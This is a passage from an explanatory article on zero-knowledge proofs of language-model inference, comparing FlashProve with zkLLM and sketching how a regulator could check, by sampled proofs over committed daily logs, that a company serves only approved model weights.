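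Pal and colleagues measured 38 minutes for a 100-token reply with their protocol, compared with ten hours for the older proof system zkLLM. The comparison favors their protocol because the zkLLM times grow in proportion to the length of the reply, as if zkLLM proved the entire text again for every new token. A single zkLLM proof over the finished text would probably take not much longer than the six minutes they measured for one token, but it would not hide the prompt from the provider. A single server could also compute on fully encrypted text, without any assumption about collusion, but Pal and colleagues cite about ten minutes for one pass of 128 tokens through BERT-Base, which has only 110 million parameters.

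### A regulator who wants only approved models served

Suppose a company answers a million requests a day and a regulator has approved three of its models. ENTER.CO notes that with FlashProve, the regulator could demand proof that the company serves only those models, and would not need to see its weights or hardware. The regulator would still have to obtain the prompts and replies.

The regulator can avoid reading anyone's conversations by sending its own prompts. It opens ordinary accounts, submits 300 prompts, and checks the proofs against the three approved weight commitments. If an unapproved model writes a random 1% of all replies, the regulator has a 95% chance of catching it. Existing proof systems can support this test, within their limits on length and decoding. But the test works only if the company can't recognise the regulator's accounts, and it will miss a model that serves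 only one large customer.

Committed transcripts would cover the real traffic. Each night, the company publishes the top hash of the day's log and the number of entries. A public source of random numbers then selects 300 entries. For each one, the company must prove that the hidden prompt and reply match the entry and that one of the three approved models gives this reply to the prompt. A missing proof counts as a violation. At FlashProve's speed, the 300 proofs would take one GPU about 48 minutes and add 2 to 3% to the company's GPU use. Checking them would take one processor thread an hour and three quarters. To detect an unapproved model that writes 0.1% of replies, the regulator would need about 3,000 proofs a day. The company would also have to serve the integer versions of its models.

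The regulator would still have to establish that the log is complete. It could encourage customers to check their entries, and it could compare the number of entries with the company's billing records. *AViD Workshop 2026* also mentions early work on classifying the workloads of AI chips from their power use without revealing secrets. If the logged requests account for only half of the power that a data centre uses for inference, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

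The regulator must also decide what to approve, because an approved set of weights can behave badly under a new system prompt. If it approved a `model_id` from FlashProve-Next instead of the weights, every change to the hidden prompt would need a new approval, but the looser thresholds would apply to each reply. If the regulator wanted an expert's opinion on whether the replies were harmful, an expert would have to read the selected conversations and sign a verdict on each.
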